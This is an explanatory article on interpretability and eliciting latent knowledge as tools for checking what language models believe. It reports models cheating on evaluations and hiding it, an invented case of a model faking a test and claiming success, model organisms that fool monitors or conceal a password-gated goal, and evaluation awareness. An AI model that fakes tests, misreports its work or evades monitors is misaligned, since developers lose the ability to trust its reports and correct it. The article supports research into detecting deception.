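# Interpretability and eliciting latent knowledge as ways to verify what an AI model believes

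## Why researchers want to read a model's beliefs from the inside

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. People mostly judge such a model by its output, which includes its answers, its actions and, in recent models, its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before an answer). Two lines of research try to check that output against the computation behind it. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network, and some researchers in the field want to find out what a model takes to be true from the numbers it computes. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. The knowledge is called latent because the model uses it in its predictions or actions but may not report it.

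For example, suppose a developer asks a model to fix a function that calculates delivery dates, and to confirm the fix by running the project's test. The fix fails the test. The model then replaces the test with a single line that always passes, runs it, and tells the developer that the function works and the test confirms it. The developer sees a passing test and a confident message.

Similar cases are common. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looked for rule-breaking shortcuts in its tests of models' hacking skills. AISI reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) that every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat.

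### From text to activations

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, typically thousands of numbers long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. In the standard design, the transformer, each layer does its work in two steps. An attention step brings in information from the lists at earlier positions in the text, and a small network then transforms each position's list separately. If $h_i^{\ell}$ is the list at position $i$ going into layer $\ell$, then (leaving out some rescaling)

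$a_i = h_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{Attn}(h_1^{\ell}, \dots, h_i^{\ell})$ and $h_i^{\ell+1} = a_i + \mathrm{MLP}(a_i)$.

An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer while processing a piece of text. The model uses the last layer's list to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

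When the model in the example writes that the function "works", the activations at that word depend on everything earlier in the session, including the edit that gutted the test, so the information was available to the computation. It is harder to know whether the activations hold that information in a form anyone can find, because training, rather than an engineer, determines what the activations represent.

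### What training rewards

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers in its attention and network steps that stay fixed once training ends. In the first and longest stage, the model processes an enormous amount of text, and each adjustment makes the actual next token a little more probable. This gives the model a great deal of information about the world but doesn't specifically train it to state that information. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, points out that people write false things all the time. The most likely continuation of a text is therefore not always the truest one.

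A second stage turns the text predictor into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described the method that later work built on. First, people write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. People then rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, pushes the model towards the kind of answer that people rank highly. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The models trained this way were also more truthful.

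Raters can reward only what they notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguished between what developers want (a correct program), what hurried people approve, and the automatic score that stands in for those people during training. Their programming problems had an average of about 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. But people checking a program in a pilot study wrote about 2.4 simple tests for it, so the training rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests.

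Ten students with programming experience then judged programs from before and after this training, with ten minutes for each program. Their approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely changed, and the share of programs they misjudged rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The model had learned to write partly wrong programs that still passed every test its evaluators designed, and its code had become harder to read. The effect was larger on questions about long passages. With one of the two reward schemes, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards.

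These models were small by present standards, and the study deliberately limited the evaluators' time, so the percentages are weak evidence about a model of late 2026. But the mechanism does not obviously depend on size. Training can reward a model for appearing to succeed whenever the grader can't fully check for what the developer wants.

### Truth, belief and statement

Wen and colleagues' result does not show whether the trained model in any sense knew that its programs were wrong. It may instead have picked up habits that happen to fool people. Asking which is the case requires distinguishing what is true, what the model believes and what it says. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, uses this distinction to define accuracy as the match between belief and truth, and honesty as the match between statement and belief.

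In the faked test example, the function is broken, the model represents it as broken, and the model says it works. This is a lie, meaning a statement the model believes to be false (*The MASK Benchmark* also requires that the model intend the listener to believe it). If a second model runs an outdated test by mistake, gets a pass and sends the same message, it is wrong but honest. A third model believes its repair failed and fakes the test, but the repair was sound and the error was in the original test. This model is lying when it says the function works, even though the statement is true.

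A developer who carefully checks the function itself will find that the first two models' statements are false and the third's is true. The check will not distinguish the first model from the second, which matters because the second needs better tools and the first needs a different fix. A lie detector (any method that classifies a model's statement as a lie or as honest) should flag the first and the third.

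When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models did not consistently acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often reported the action but described it as allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes reflect a genuine misunderstanding of the rules. The transcripts alone are not enough to tell which cases were misunderstandings.

*The MASK Benchmark* infers a model's belief from its answers alone. It treats the answer a model gives under no pressure to deceive as its belief, provided that the answer is consistent with its replies to related questions. This is reasonable if the model lies only under pressure, but it fails if the model gives the same false answer in every setting.

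### The case for looking inside

Researchers want access to a model's internals because a model can produce whatever text its training rewarded, including text about itself. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice describes reviewing runs in which an automatic grader had marked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as cheating. The model's account was convincing enough that the grader at first seemed wrong. Closer inspection showed that the model had reported numbers slightly but materially different from those in its code.

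Reading the chain of thought only partly solves this problem. AISI found that models often did not reason about their cheating there, and that some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI can still often detect cheating from the outside by combining human review with an automated monitor.

Behavioural tests are also limited by the situations they cover. Suppose the developer gives the model a thousand repair jobs and finds no faked test. The result applies to those jobs and perhaps to similar ones, but it is much weaker evidence about a job with a tight deadline, or one in a codebase where nobody will look at the tests again.

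The sample is even less reliable if the model can tell it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

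The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they might be in a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured substantially raised its success rate if the description was correct and lowered it if the description was wrong.

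That may explain a result of peralice's. In one environment built to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, and in 7% once the prompt included a line calling the environment part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line gives away the purpose as well as the fact of the test. (Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The whole experiment took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative.)

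So to interpret a clean test record, a developer needs to know what the model believed the test was. Anthropic has begun to study this from the inside. An investigator with interpretability tools examines transcripts of its automated audits, and a judge scores how strongly the internal readouts connect a sense of being tested to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached the threshold, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection seems fair, because a transcript would count toward the 43% whether awareness made the model more careful or more careless.

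Reading a model's beliefs from the inside is attractive because researchers have such good access to it. They can routinely record every neuron in a neural network and re-run the network with one fact changed, which an interrogator cannot do with a human suspect. They can record responses to as many inputs as they like, and Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* notes that recordings over millions of inputs are not unusual. To show how much these advantages matter, *the case for radical optimism about interpretability* considers how far research would get if nobody could copy, pause or re-run AIs, and each AI could have at most ten electrodes, all too coarse to pick out a single circuit.

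For the faked test, an overseer with the model's weights can save the session just before the final message, restore the original test in one copy and leave the fake in another, and compare the activations number by number. A pattern that appears whenever the test is fake and disappears whenever it is real may be the model's record that the test is fake, but it may also reflect other differences in wording between the two sessions. Access to every activation still falls far short of understanding them, and some researchers doubt that interpretability alone will ever support high confidence.

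### FAR.AI's argument for internal tools

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (March 2026), by the Deception Team at the safety research organisation FAR.AI, is the fullest recent statement of the case. White-box tools use a model's internals, while black-box monitoring uses only its inputs and outputs, usually by having a second model review them. The team worries that a model could acquire aims its developers did not intend, deceive them during evaluation, and do harm after release, for instance by corrupting the training data of later models. A working lie detector would let developers find such failures before release, change the training and test again, whereas without one they may have only one chance to get the training right.

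To show where black-box monitoring falls short, the team built several model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden behaviour so that researchers can test detection methods on them. The first was a monitor that judged dangerous responses accurately on nearly all inputs, but always declared its own transcripts safe when they gave help with biological weapons. It recognised its own transcripts without any label.

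A monitor that developers do trust may be too weak. Another model organism, given a programming problem and one test case, wrote code that returned the expected answer only for that case, and added a dubious argument for not solving the general problem. A small monitor, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accepted this even after being warned to look for that trick. The faked delivery-date test would be a similar case if the model sent a plausible excuse with it.

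The team's third model organism is the most relevant to belief. It always used the word "incidentally" when answering physics questions, and it convincingly denied having this goal unless the questioner supplied a password. Because it admitted the goal when given the password, the team thinks it reasonable to say that the model knew its goal all along. A monitor without the password may find no evidence of that knowledge in the text.

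These examples show that a failure can occur, but not how often it occurs in models that nobody built to fail. A monitor stronger than an 8-billion-parameter model might well have rejected the bad excuse. The team also leaves open how well black-box monitors work when training pushes a model to evade them, citing evidence that models struggle to hide their reasoning on hard tasks.

Its positive argument is that a model which deceives strategically, lying only when it will get away with it and keeping its story consistent, probably needs an internal representation of the truth it conceals. The team grants that a reflexive "No" to "Are you misaligned?" might not require one. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations to predict a property such as true or false, could then detect that representation. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation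 by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. People don't have to trust a probe the way they would have to trust a second model, because a probe has no goals that the first model could appeal to.

The team acknowledges that a linear probe can find only what the model encodes linearly. The probe may also detect the wrong feature, one that accompanies lying in the training examples but not elsewhere, and the team says that how well probes carry over to new situations is under-explored. Wen and colleagues had already run into a similar problem. They tested a probing method on their own models, which had come to mislead people through ordinary training, and it did no better than chance, though it had been almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. It is impossible to tell from the score alone whether the probe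 missed the models' representation of their errors or the models had none.

Models might also learn to hide information from the probe. The team expects this to be harder than fooling a black-box monitor, because a model's existing representations support its abilities and ordinary training puts less pressure on those representations than on outputs.

### Reading and training to report

Interpretability and ELK are different ways of trying to learn the same fact. An interpretability researcher looks in the delivery-date model's activations, without changing the model, for a pattern that tracks whether the test is real. An ELK researcher wants an answer in words. The usual proposal is to train a reporter, a component that takes the model's internal state and a question such as "Does this test still check the function?" and replies. Paul Christiano and the Alignment Research Center, who posed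 the ELK problem, illustrated it with a vault whose security cameras an intruder may have fooled.

FAR.AI's team describes an intermediate approach, in which researchers could ask the model whether its previous answer was what a fully informed user would expect, write "yes" as the model's reply, and check whether a detector reading the model's internals flags that "yes" as a lie. The team says it is still unknown whether detectors work on words the model did not choose.

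The two approaches overlap in practice, since a probe trained on examples labelled true and false is already a very small reporter. Both are also limited by the fact that people can label only the cases they can check, such as repairs where someone has compared the test with the original. The developer wants the answer for the repairs that nobody has checked.

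## What counts as a belief in a language model

To find out whether the model that repaired the delivery-date function knows its test is fake, a researcher must decide what kind of internal state would count as knowing. A difference in activations between a real test and a fake one is not enough, because it may reflect only that the test file has become very short.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) treat whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical question. Some critics think they have none, because a language model only predicts which words follow which. These critics include Emily Bender, whose paper with colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", and Murray Shanahan, who argued that a bare language model has no notion of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann think the critics infer too much from the goal of training. An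 investor may care only about profit, but she will still form beliefs about companies, because accurate ones help her make money. A text predictor might keep track of what is true for a similar reason. But systems can sometimes succeed without accurate beliefs, or without any, so Levinstein and Herrmann don't conclude that models have them.

### Four conditions

Economists can measure a person's beliefs by offering bets. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains tomorrow than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. This method doesn't work well for a model, which can't collect the dollar. But researchers can read and change every number inside a model, so Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking among those numbers for a representation of truth or falsehood that the model uses to produce its text. They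 give four conditions that such a representation should meet, and it can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. The idea comes from the philosophy of interpretation. Someone trying to understand speakers of an unknown language starts by assuming they are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and interprets their views on harder subjects, such as monetary policy, later.

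Coherence means that the readings are consistent with one another. A sentence and its negation should get opposite readings, two wordings of the same claim should get the same reading, and the method should also work on combinations such as "A and B". Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Use means that the model relies on the representation as it would on a belief, so changing the representation changes the output appropriately.

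Suppose a researcher finds a signal in the delivery-date model's activations that scores every sentence about code between 0 and 1. On a thousand sentences about popular software libraries, the score falls on the correct side of 0.5 for 96% of them, so the signal is accurate. "This function accepts leap years" scores 0.93, a paraphrase scores 0.91 and the negation scores 0.08, so the signal is also coherent. But in the session's private project, "The test still checks the function" scores about 0.5 whether the test is real or fake, so the signal is not uniform. The researcher then forces the leap-year score down to 0.08 while the model is writing a program that depends on the function accepting leap years. The model writes the same program, so it does not seem to use the signal.

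This invented signal might record whether public documentation supports a sentence. For a well-documented library that nearly always coincides with the truth, and consistent documentation won't support both a sentence and its negation. Levinstein and Herrmann list many properties that could fool a researcher in this way, including "true and easily verified online" and "believed by most Westerners". The danger is hard to remove because researchers can only label sentences whose truth is settled, and on those sentences the rival properties mostly agree with truth. (When Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that did well on plain statements, most fell below chance on negated ones.)

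Coherence does not isolate truth either. For any sentence $x$ and any property $P$ that it might have,

$\Pr(x \wedge P) + \Pr(\neg(x \wedge P)) = 1$,

so "true and commonly believed" obeys the same law of probability as "true". A probe that looks only for this kind of consistency could settle on either.

The requirement that a model use its beliefs rules out some of these false candidates. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster who predicts the market very well by reversing an uncle's stock tips, which are always wrong. The forecasts draw all their information from the uncle, but he does not believe them, since he buys shares according to his own tips. A probe's output could likewise be accurate and drawn entirely from a model's internal states without being what the model believes.

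Use is also the hardest condition to test, because nobody can fully explain how a large model chooses its words. True beliefs would help both a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive, but the two would write different things. Failing the uniformity condition counts less against a model having beliefs. A model might store facts about public libraries in one place and facts about the current session in another. It could then track the truth in both areas without having a single representation that a researcher can read. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that they require uniformity partly because it is useful to people, and they cite weak evidence that current models lack it.

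### Descriptions of agents and descriptions of algorithms

The claim that a model believes its test is fake describes a whole agent, and it is useful because, together with the agent's aims, it predicts what the agent will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting a system the intentional stance. Interpretability instead describes the steps by which some activations produce others. A deception detector built on interpretability needs a rule for inferring beliefs and aims from those steps, and no one knows such a rule.

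In the simplest case, each belief would correspond to one internal variable. Something like this seems to hold for refusals, where researchers have found a direction in activation space that reliably makes a model decline a request. But a model might store the same fact in several slightly different forms, and the wording of the question might determine which one it uses. Some beliefs might not correspond to any separate part of the model. A chess program that searches through possible continuations knows, in a useful sense, that one move is better than another, but this knowledge lies in the search as a whole. Looking for a separate part that contains it would be like the mistake Gilbert Ryle described, in which a visitor tours a university's buildings and then asks where the university is.

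Deception is harder to identify than belief because it also involves a purpose and a view of someone else's mind. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome. Their example is a dog that whines as if it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may simply have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at a plainly sceptical owner, that is some evidence of a habit. The delivery-date model may likewise have learned that passing tests brings reward, without having any view about what the developer will think. A researcher could tell it that the developer has already read the new test and see whether it still offers the pass as proof. Smith and colleagues think that for current models the facts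 about belief and intent may, at worst, be underdetermined.

One reply is that prediction and control may not need a rule linking the two kinds of description. If a signal rises whenever a model fakes a test, a developer can use it to choose which repairs to inspect, then see from those inspections how often the signal is right. The developer can do this whether or not the signal deserves the name "belief". Herrmann and Levinstein lean this way, since they want a representation that can "fruitfully play the role of belief".

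The reply is convincing where people can check the behaviour afterwards. It helps less with the case that worries safety researchers most, a future model that deceives its developers on purpose. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has the confidently labelled examples needed to test a detector for such deception. A developer who applies a signal to a new kind of case needs some reason to expect it to work there, and understanding why the signal rises would be a good reason.

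### Inferring a belief from many answers

Researchers can also use the predictive approach without examining a model's internals. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to many different prompts about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, forecasting the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the secret werewolf among them.

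For each case the model answered 16 prompts. In three, it estimated how likely the event was, once as a number and twice by choosing among five categories. In the other 13, it made a yes-or-no decision. For example, it might decide whether to take a bet that wins two points if a certain player is the werewolf and loses one point otherwise. Taking that bet gains points on average only if the probability is above a third. Other prompts set the same threshold directly or expressed it through the penalties for the two possible mistakes.

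Smolin and Wilder assumed that a hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1 lay behind all 16 answers. They treated the stated probability as a noisy reading of $z$, and for each yes-or-no decision $a_j$ they fitted

$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z)$, with $\beta_j > 0$,

where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A higher $z$ always makes a "yes" more likely, $\beta_j$ sets how sharply the decision responds, and the model is evenly split where $\operatorname{logit}(z) = -\alpha_j/\beta_j$. After fitting these values on one set of cases, Smolin and Wilder took new cases, inferred $z$ from some of the answers and predicted the rest. If the answers had little to do with one another, this would fail.

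For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of outcomes in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. Weaker models were less predictable and more affected by wording. They often acted only at higher probabilities when the prompt described the decision as a bet.

For the best models, the stated probability alone had more than 90% of the above-chance predictive value of all the other answers combined. So in these tasks, asking a strong model how likely something is reveals nearly everything about its belief that its other answers would.

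But nothing in the prompts gave the models a reason to hide anything. A model that told the same false story in all 16 answers would also look coherent, and the method, like *The MASK Benchmark*, would count the story as the model's belief. Smolin and Wilder describe their test as purely predictive, and accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

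### When a model does not act on what it represents

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compares models' internal activations with what they say and do. Three openly available models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) played repeated two-action games, a form of poker, and a hidden-identity game called The Chameleon. Each game had a hidden fact relevant to playing well, such as the opponent's strategy or private card. The researchers trained linear probes to predict that fact from the activations just before the model chose an action. They also asked the model to state the fact, and recorded what it did.

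The probes were more accurate than the models' own statements in four of five comparisons. In the two-action games, a player who best responded to the probed belief would have earned more than the model did in about 95% of games. For Llama, this player would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement over the model's actual play. The models also had a bias, unrelated to strategy, towards whichever action was labelled A.

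Whether the models knew how their opponents played but failed to act on it depends on whether a model must use a representation for it to count as a belief. Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the best estimate that a linear probe can extract, and say that the model need not use it. When they pushed the activations towards a different belief about the opponent's strategy, the model's play moved closer to what that belief would call for in only about 70% of trials, where 50% is chance. In poker, gpt-oss stayed at about chance. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, the representation is accurate, but the evidence that the model uses it is weak.

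A control experiment by Sobotka and colleagues adds to the doubt. They trained an equally simple predictor on the raw game record, without the model. It did far worse than the probe on most of the hidden facts they tried, which suggests that the model had done real inference. The exception was the opponent's strategy, which is close to a count of past moves, and the payoff result depends on that fact. Still, the models also made poor use of the beliefs they stated in words, so the probe alone does not explain the gap between belief and action.

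These results are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's because Sobotka and colleagues compared stated beliefs with the truth, while Smolin and Wilder compared them with the model's other answers. The models in the games were also weaker, and the two-action prompt told them to reply with a single letter. With GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap between belief and action largely closed in two-action games but reopened with three actions. A verification tool's reading of what a model represents may therefore be a poor guide to what the model will do.

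### The network's belief or the persona's

A language model writes as a persona, such as the helpful assistant, and the network may represent things that the persona does not believe. Similarly, a novelist knows who committed the murder while writing a detective who suspects the wrong person. In the delivery-date session, the network might represent the test as fake while also representing an assistant who thinks it is real.

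Which of these a developer should look for depends on what drives the model's actions. The persona selection model, the view that training mainly settles which character the network plays, suggests that the assistant's aims and beliefs drive them. If so, the assistant's belief is the natural target. But if the network has its own aims and the assistant only hides them, a detector that reads the assistant's belief would fail to flag a message that the network represents as false. A developer can test whose belief a signal tracks by having the model write a speech by someone who thinks the Earth is flat. If the signal indicates "true" at the words "the Earth is flat", it tracks the speaker's belief.

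The ambiguity affects the examples used to test detectors. Assistants have historically been reluctant to deceive, so researchers often place them in a fictional scenario that encourages it. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model in such a scenario is trying to deceive anyone or is playing a deceptive character as instructed. They also found that prompts sometimes appear to change what the model believes. A statement may then be honest even if it contradicts the model's answer in another conversation, which is a problem for any test that compares answers across conversations.

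Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's beliefs depend on the conversation. They had two models reason about the same case several times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had just written. Answers given after one line of reasoning still helped predict decisions made after another, though usually less well. A model's beliefs therefore seem to depend partly on its trained weights and partly on the session, so a measurement taken before the model reasons may soon be out of date.

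### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by choosing the belief themselves. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B and tested how deeply the model held them. The facts ranged from plausible news to claims that contradict basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The paper compared three methods: stating the fact in a persuasive prompt, editing the weights directly, and synthetic document finetuning. In the third, another model writes tens of thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the fact for granted, and the target model trains on them as it would on ordinary text.

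Slocum and colleagues tested how deep a model's beliefs were by checking whether they affected related tasks, survived challenge, and resembled the model's genuine knowledge internally. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the related tasks included writing smart-oven software and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To challenge the belief, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, and they had a second model argue against the fact over four turns.

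Direct editing did poorly on every test. Prompted models used the implanted fact in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Training on synthetic documents produced beliefs that mostly survived challenge, except when the fact was absurd. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. There may be no single answer to whether that model believes the law.

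The internal evidence did not always match the behaviour. Ordinary truth probes classified most prompted facts as true, although the models stopped asserting them under pressure. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. These identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones that came from synthetic documents. Even when a probe separates the two, this does not prove that the model disbelieves the falsehoods, because the probe may be responding to a quirk of the synthetic documents, which used more words expressing surprise than normal web text.

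Implanted beliefs are useful for testing lie detectors. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 model organisms whose hidden beliefs showed in their chain of thought and carried over to new tasks. Smith and colleagues warn that even after training a model to have a belief, researchers still have to show that it has one.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one small model to believe any fact placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They counted a success when the model acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from. Training on ten thousand facts raised the success rate from 0.09 to 0.86 on simple questions about facts outside the training set. However, the model's belief in a tagged fact was weaker under push-back than a belief implanted by training on that fact alone.

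They also checked the activations for words such as "false" and "mistaken", using a tool that translates a middle layer's activations into words. The tool produced many such words when the original model processed a false fact, but few when the trained model did. This is some evidence that the training changed more than the model's outward behaviour.

Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning that penalised the model for mentioning the tag, even in its chain of thought. The success rate rose on several tests, but they warn that this measure also became harder to trust, because the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the tag.

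## Eliciting latent knowledge: training a model to report what it knows

Sutradhar and Roger's warning applies to any attempt to train a model to be open about its beliefs, because people can reward only the answers they can check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made this difficulty the subject of *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a long report for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works mainly on theory. (EleutherAI's page of the same name describes a separate project.)

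### The diamond in the SmartVault

The report's main example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and moving parts that guards a diamond. An AI operates the vault because no person can work out how to combine all its defences against the elaborate tricks thieves may try. The AI's core is a predictor, a neural network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI considers many sequences, scores the predicted footage with a model of human judgement, and carries out the sequence that looks best.

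Some sequences lead to footage of a diamond on its pedestal because the diamond is still there, while others lead to the same footage because a thief has left a fake or the camera no longer shows the room. The AI would rate them all equally. Yet the predictor seems to distinguish these cases, since it could hardly predict what a hacked camera will show without tracking the hack.

More cameras would help, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu don't want to depend on them, partly because a capable enough system might fool every camera, and partly because people would then be adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

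They would rather question the predictor through a reporter, an extra output attached to the predictor's network. The reporter reuses the computation that the predictor uses to work out what is going on, and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" To train it, people label scenes they fully understand, for instance because a weak AI is running the vault and its attempts at tampering are obvious. The hope is that if the reporter learns to answer honestly in these scenes, it will also do so in scenes that nobody understands.

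### Two reporters and 1,000 labels

Christiano, Cotra and Xu test this hope on a simple case in which the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the values of the variables that point to it. Given the known values, such as the footage so far, the net determines probabilities for the rest. A person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag", while the predictor's net might have a separate variable for what occupies each point in space.

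A direct translator would look through those points, find the diamond and set the person's variable to match. A human simulator would ignore them. It would take only the actions and the predicted footage, and work out what a person who saw both would conclude. If $z$ is the predictor's internal state, $a$ the actions, $v(z)$ the predicted footage and $q$ the question, then

$\mathrm{translator}(q, z) = T_q(z)$ and $\mathrm{simulator}(q, z) = H_q(a, v(z))$,

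where $T_q$ translates the state into an answer and $H_q$ is a person's reasoning from the evidence. The human simulator has to give the same answer about any two scenes that share their actions and footage, even if the diamond is present in only one of them.

Suppose people label 1,000 scenes and get 20 of them wrong, and the predictor is always right. Both reporters then receive 100 new scenes in which the diamond disappears and no person could tell.

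| Reporter | Labels matched, of 1,000 | True answers, of 1,000 | True answers in the 100 scenes of undetectable tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 1,000 | 980 | 0 |
| Direct translator | 980 | 1,000 | 100 |

Training compares answers with labels, so it prefers the human simulator, whose only advantage is that it copies the 20 mistakes. If people correct those labels, both reporters match all 1,000 and the data favours neither. The result then depends on which solution the network finds easier to learn. (Researchers have since trained models to err on purpose, partly to see which of these two reporters a probe resembles.)

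An obvious response is to penalise some feature of the human simulator. If $R$ measures that feature and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, training minimises

$\text{share of labels missed} + \lambda R$.

In the example, training favors the direct translator only if $\lambda (R_{\text{simulator}} - R_{\text{translator}}) > 0.02$. With perfect labels, any positive difference is enough. Christiano, Cotra and Xu assume perfect labels for most of the report, reasoning that a penalty that works with perfect labels will also work with some small number of errors.

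They expect errors to be the easier problem, though the standard is demanding, since they discuss error rates as low as one in a billion. Trainers could count an answer as wrong only when they are sure another is better, use an AI to point out reasons for doubt, and recheck the few labels that unusually influence the reporter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had earlier described much the same failure, seems to have put more weight on the errors.

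A reporter for the delivery-date model could go wrong in the same way. On repairs that people have checked carefully, "the function works" and "a developer who sees this test result will think the function works" nearly always get the same label. But if the model fakes a test well enough to fool the developer, the second statement can be true when the first is false.

### The builder and the breaker

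The report proceeds as a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who describes a world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside and how people label scenes. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead. The builder may answer that the world is inconsistent, or that training would not really produce the bad reporter. If this answer succeeds, the breaker has to find another world, and if it fails, the builder has to find another method.

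The breaker's world only has to be possible, however unlikely. Christiano, Cotra and Xu judge methods by the worst case because they fear that a method suited to AI at about human level could stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to invent another. They also find this approach quicker, because they can test many methods on paper in the time one experiment takes. And they think it would be strange for a sound method to fail just because the predictor is a Bayes net.

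The drawback is that a method ruled out by a counterexample might still work on every model anyone ever builds. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges on its home page that its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. The counterexamples below therefore show that nobody has a method guaranteed to work, but they give no estimate of how often an actual reporter would be a human simulator.

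### Plain questions with known answers

To win a round, the breaker has to show that the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer and knows that the answer is wrong. The report calls this the narrow version of ELK. It covers questions that people already understand, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and leaves out borderline cases and concepts that people lack.

The breaker can propose a theft by any method, however exotic. In the discussion under the Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, Cotra describes a robber whose technology nobody could explain to the diamond's owners in the time available. The owners would still understand that the diamond is gone, so the reporter should tell them that.

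Christiano, Cotra and Xu list signs of knowledge but don't define it. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks a fact, and the model predicts well because of this. This requirement is close to Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions of accuracy and use. It is stricter than requiring only that a probe could extract the fact from the model's activations.

A harder case is an AI that describes the world as constantly changing physical fields, with no lasting objects. If someone asks it whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago, it should normally say yes. If a thief has swapped the chair for a copy, "yes" is plainly wrong. If the thief replaced the chair one splinter at a time, people may disagree about whether it is the same chair, but "nothing has happened to it" is still false. The report is mostly concerned with differences of this kind, such as whether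 a chair looks normal because it was left alone or because someone replaced it.

Charlie Steiner objected in the same discussion that what counts as the same diamond depends on the details of how people model the world. A system that searches hard for good-looking outcomes might find exactly the cases where those details matter. One respondent conceded that no precise definition of an unambiguous question exists, but pointed out that current methods fail in cases where nobody would dispute the answer. That is a fair defence of the research strategy, though it would be less reassuring to someone who had to rely on a finished reporter.

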